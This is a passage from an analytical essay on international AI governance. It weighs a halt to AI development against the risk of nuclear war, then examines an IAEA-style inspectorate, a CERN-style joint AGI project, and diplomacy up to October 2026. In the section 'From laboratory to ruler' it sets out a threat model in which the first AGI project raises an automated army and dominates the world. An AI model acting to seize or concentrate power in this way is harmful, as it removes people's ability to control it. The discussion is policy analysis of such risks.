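If the halt added 5 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war, it would do more harm than good at the low estimate and far more good than harm at the high one. Lost medical progress matters mainly at the low estimate. If it caused 120 million deaths, the halt in the first row would go from saving 70 million lives to losing 50 million. A LessWrong commenter on Yudkowsky's article similarly wrote that nearly everyone would reject the proposals if the risk were about 1% and accept them if it were 50% or more.

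Counting future generations would change the result at the low estimate of 3%. On Ord's figures, about one full-scale nuclear war in fifty would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Even 20 percentage points of added risk of such a war would therefore add only 0.4 points to the chance of losing the whole future, while the halt would remove 1.5 points. Someone who cared mainly about the distant future would then favour the halt, unless it also raised the chance of lasting tyranny enough to cancel the gain.

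Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, such as accidents at nuclear power stations. But their comparison leaves out the main transition harm, the risk of nuclear war, which inspecting a power station does not create. On the assumptions in the table, a 10% chance of extinction would justify the halt only if the halt added less than 8 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war.

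## An international inspectorate or joint project for advanced AI

Governments could also control advanced AI without halting it. They could let national developers continue under international inspection, or build the most powerful systems together in one laboratory. The usual models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the inspectorate and CERN, the European particle physics centre, for the laboratory. Neither organization is anything like a world government, but some proposals would need powers that neither has ever had.

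### Checking national developers

Governments accept IAEA inspections voluntarily, in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA keep track of their nuclear material. Inspectors visit plants, take samples and study satellite images, but the IAEA cannot punish anyone or force its way into a building. If inspectors find a violation, the IAEA's Board of Governors can report the state to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response.

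In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an International AI Agency to check that national governments write and enforce rules for AI companies. The rules would make companies assess the risks before the largest training runs, protect their systems from theft, report how they use big data centres, and let independent experts test new systems. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of existing work by government institutes that test AI systems. The institutes would agree on common safeguards at international summits, then start to monitor compliance, and only later try out inspections of data centres.

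Under a second agreement, only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips, which would give states a reason to take part. Belfield points out that each of the goods on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The threat of losing access to chips would put strong pressure on most countries, but little on the United States, whose companies design the chips, and less and less on China if it learned to make its own.

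States would give up much less than under the draft halt agreement. They could keep building more powerful AI, and would mainly lose the freedom to do so in secret or without safety rules. But the agency would need national rules to check. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, a US executive order required developers to report their largest training runs, and he treated this step as already taken. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, so the US would have to introduce such a requirement again.

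### What inspectors could miss

IAEA inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and try to notice if that much goes missing. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI. Belfield's proposals, like the halt agreement, would use the number of operations in a training run as a rough guide. He admits that they would make much less sense if better algorithms reduced the computing needed, or if developers could spread a training run over many small sites.

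According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, people who test an AI system's abilities directly must be as capable as those they inspect, whereas nuclear inspectors need not be. An agency that paid civil-service salaries would struggle to hire testers that capable away from AI companies.

Finding a violation does not stop it either. In 1993 North Korea refused the IAEA's request to inspect two suspicious sites, and the Agency reported it to the Security Council. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. Other governments failed to prevent the test despite thirteen years' warning, and with AI they might have only months of warning.

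A weak inspectorate could make matters worse by reassuring people too much. Suppose a government thinks there is a one in five chance that its rival has a secret AI project, and that inspectors would find such a project 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 9%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, finding nothing should lower the chance only to about 17%. A government that took the inspectors' report as proof that there was no project might cut its own safety work or stop its own monitoring of the rival, and would then be worse off than with no inspectors.

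Inspections could also expose secrets, which Coe and Vaynman found to be a common obstacle to arms control. Belfield describes a way to reduce this problem, in which an auditor sends a coded question to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too slowly may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about its work. A finished system is harder to test discreetly, because the testers may need the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Unlike a spy who sees a reactor and still has to build one, anyone who copies the weights has the whole system.

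A government might also use an inspectorate's findings to justify an attack. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined later that month, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. The finding did not cause the war, since Israel had long been preparing to attack and had its own reasons, but the episode probably made other governments less willing to let inspectors in.

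Finally, officials who spend years negotiating an agency may neglect the national rules that protect people sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an easier way to coordinate those rules, in which governments agree on common standards and review one another's compliance without a formal treaty, as they already do against money laundering. This would do little to stop a government determined to cheat, but the IAEA hasn't stopped such governments either.

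### A joint laboratory

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Each member pays a share of the budget and has one vote on the council. Members can still run their own particle accelerators, as Germany does, and CERN cannot stop physicists elsewhere from doing experiments.

A joint laboratory for the most dangerous AI work would need to keep its most powerful systems secret. It would end the race between countries only if they stopped doing the same work at home.

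The philosopher William MacAskill set out the most detailed recent plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Other countries, including China, could join later with fewer rights. The project would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, and members would share the profits.

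The table compares the two proposals with the bodies that inspired them.

| Body | What states give up | What happens if a state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Secrecy about civilian nuclear material and, under the 1968 treaty, the right of most states to nuclear weapons | The board can report it to the Security Council |
| Belfield's AI agency | Secrecy about the largest AI projects and the freedom to leave them unregulated | It cannot import advanced chips |
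| CERN | A share of the budget | It can lose its vote or its membership |
| Forethought's joint project | The right to train the most powerful systems independently | Members shut it out of all trade related to AI |

MacAskill tentatively thinks an international project of this kind is the best option that governments might accept. He prefers it to a project run by the United States alone because it would make a dictatorship less likely, and to one run by the United Nations because it would avoid deadlock in the Security Council. He worries mainly that it would be unlike anything governments have run before, slow and bureaucratic, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

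### Speeding up the technology

The project would fund training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get well ahead of everyone else. MacAskill accepts that this would speed up AI. He would gladly have AGI earlier if its developers had more control over the process, including the ability to stop and start.

The speed-up can be estimated from the growth of training runs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the largest runs have grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a run three times larger would come about nine months early, and one ten times larger about eighteen months early. The project would have to pause for that long just to avoid reaching each level of ability sooner than the world would have without it. MacAskill thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable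 at the most dangerous stage. This is plausible, but the members would have to use their lead to pause and not to get further ahead.

The founding governments might not keep their lead for long. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One is Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which lost many secrets to Soviet spies. Ord concluded that an AI project with similar security would also leak its key ideas, and that rivals would stay close behind. A project with nine founding governments would give spies more targets.

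### From laboratory to ruler

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it. Whoever runs the project decides what goals to give the system and whom it should obey. If AGI then speeds up AI research enough to produce superintelligence quickly, the project might be able to raise an automated army, disarm every other country without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a rival system. The people running the project would then decide whether to hand power back.

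This depends on unknowns such as whether developers can control such systems and how fast research would accelerate. MacAskill and Hadshar call their scenario speculative. They think a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government could take it over first.

A coalition of governments is less likely than a single government to turn into a dictatorship, since its members can oppose one another. But MacAskill and Hadshar also point out that a coalition would be harder for outsiders to restrain, because it would be stronger to begin with and could include every country that makes essential parts for AI chips. Suppose an American project had a 20% chance of dominating the world and, if it did, a 25% chance of becoming a dictatorship. The overall risk would be 5%. If a joint project that dominated the world had only a 10% chance of becoming a dictatorship,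 it would be safer than the American project if its chance of dominating were 30%, for an overall risk of 3%, but more dangerous if that chance were 60%, for an overall risk of 6%.

They would limit control to democracies, partly because a global vote might favour authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries likely to join the project. MacAskill admits that such a small group of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks the realistic alternative may be control by one country.

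Countries left out would have reason to act before the project succeeded. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that these countries might steal the system, neglect safety to catch up, or attack data centres. They propose that the project share its profits with outsiders and promise never to violate their sovereignty. The money could help, but the promise faces the commitment problem Fearon described, because a project able to disarm every army could later break it.

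Even the founders might join partly under pressure. MacAskill lists ways other countries could push the United States into sharing control. Countries that make essential equipment for AI chips could refuse to sell it, and some governments could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war if the United States went ahead alone. He thinks such threats would seem less far-fetched once AGI was close. He also thinks they might not have to be very credible, because the United States would give up little by agreeing, but some threats are dangerous even if nobody means to carry them out.

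### Dividing control

The safeguards in MacAskill's plan are mostly meant to keep the United States from taking over the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the nine founders. Any four founders, or the United States alone, could therefore block a major decision.

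Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to a switch that could shut them down. If engineers can find a way to do it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it unless six of the nine agreed. These measures would make it harder for an American president to seize the project. But computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it, so soldiers who took over a working data centre might not need the other founders' parts. The switches would also have to work after the soldiers arrived. And if hospitals and banks came to depend on the system, a single nervous or hacked government could do a lot of damage by turning it off.

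*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes safeguards inside the project. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, and different people would be responsible for managing that risk. The project would also have plans ready in case someone stole the model or tried to seize power from within.

A narrow mandate would limit the power someone could gain by seizing the project. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, members could train even very large systems outside the project if the project approved and could check that the systems would not be able to automate much AI research. Companies could then keep making medical or industrial AI. A narrow mandate would be less reassuring once the project had superintelligence, because whoever controlled the superintelligence could gain more power without a wider legal mandate.

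MacAskill also wants the arrangement to expire, as he recommends for all major new institutions of this kind in *How to make the future better*. His model is Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States and its allies set it up in 1964 under a temporary agreement, after only two years of preparation. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, in return for a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped its share at 40% and ended an American company's right to manage the system.

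The United States gave up control of Intelsat when everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. Its lead in AI might grow instead, and Hadshar and MacAskill accept that this might make it less willing to strike such a bargain. The draft treaty for AGI would allow the temporary arrangement to last until 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever came first. At the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, those five years would bring at least fifty years' worth of technological progress, and the other members would be asking for their share of power when they were least able to insist on it. A deadline before AGI would be much safer, though nobody can be sure when AGI will arrive.

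Another of MacAskill's proposals has better timing. His plan, published by Forethought, is for the United States to commit in advance to a one-month pause, which would start when a panel of experts judged that AI was about to speed up its own development. Governments that also paused could send delegates to a convention to draft treaties on new weapons, the use of resources in space and further AI development. At that point, other countries could still make effective threats. One reader replied that the panel might trigger the pause too early, or that everyone might wait for a moment that never came and neglect dangers that built up gradually.

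A right of withdrawal would protect some members more than others. A state that left CERN would lose access to CERN's experiments, whereas a small country that left the AI project would risk losing access to the most important technology in the world, so it would rarely use its right. If the United States left, it could keep half of the project's data centres, because they are on its own soil. The right to leave would therefore strengthen the United States, which the other safeguards are meant to restrain.

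### A duty that states may already have

States may not be entirely free to refuse regulation. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under it, states should not delay protecting against potentially irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. They combine this with the right to life in human rights law, which obliges governments to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. They conclude that states have to act, since experts generally agree that the risk is above zero.

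Both steps are open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires. The main treaty on the right to life is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, and the United States has long denied that its duties under the covenant extend to people abroad. The precautionary principle can also support opposing an international project, since a powerful one could do irreversible harm too.

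If governments already have a duty to regulate AI, they would give up less sovereignty than it seems by agreeing to do so. But a government might meet that duty with national laws alone. And if it breached the duty, other states would not be entitled to bomb its data centres, because the United Nations Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission.

### Where diplomacy stood in October 2026

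Governments had not begun to create either an inspectorate or a joint laboratory. The closest they had come was an agreement between the United States and China to talk. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead. The next exchange was due by November.

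Two weeks earlier, Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

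On 29 September Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers only American companies, so it would give a Chinese official little assurance about what those companies are doing. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026).

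The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments exchange views, but neither can inspect a data centre. China wants to go further and has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, likewise recommends a system centred on the United Nations. The United States told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is binding, but Druzin and colleagues note that it does not specifically address the risk of extinction.

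The history of nuclear treaties may show what could change this. Hatz cites a study that contrasts the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 1968 each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. According to the study, the major powers are unlikely to reach a broad agreement on AI until they share a view of what a stable balance would look like. If so, the new dialogue could be useful even if it produces no treaty for years. But MacAskill's project would start under American control, which makes it more like the Baruch Plan.

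### How much of the objection applies

Governments can create an inspectorate without force or upheaval, contrary to one premise of the objection. They founded both the IAEA and CERN by treaty, without war. The premise that the attempt would do great harm is also doubtful, because failed talks do little harm, as in 1946. An inspectorate could easily do more good than harm once it existed. If it reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it could raise the risk of a nuclear war that killed 5 billion people by almost 0.16 points before the harm outweighed the good. But an inspectorate that prevented nothing would do net harm if it created even a little false confidence.

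The objection is stronger against a joint project intended to be the only one. China might join willingly, but if it refused, the members would have to cut it off from AI trade and hope that it neither attacked nor raced to catch up. Whether founding the project did great harm would then depend largely on how much of a threat China's leaders thought it posed to them. The project would also carry a much higher risk of lasting tyranny than an inspectorate, because inspectors would not own the technology they were checking.

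A joint laboratory that did only safety research would avoid most of this. It could publish its findings, as CERN does, and would need no monopoly or power over outsiders. It would not stop anyone from racing, and it might encourage some developers to release risky systems sooner. Hatz reports a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which money spent on safety sometimes increases the overall danger for this reason. But governments could close the laboratory if that happened, whereas they might not be able to close a project that had already built superintelligence.
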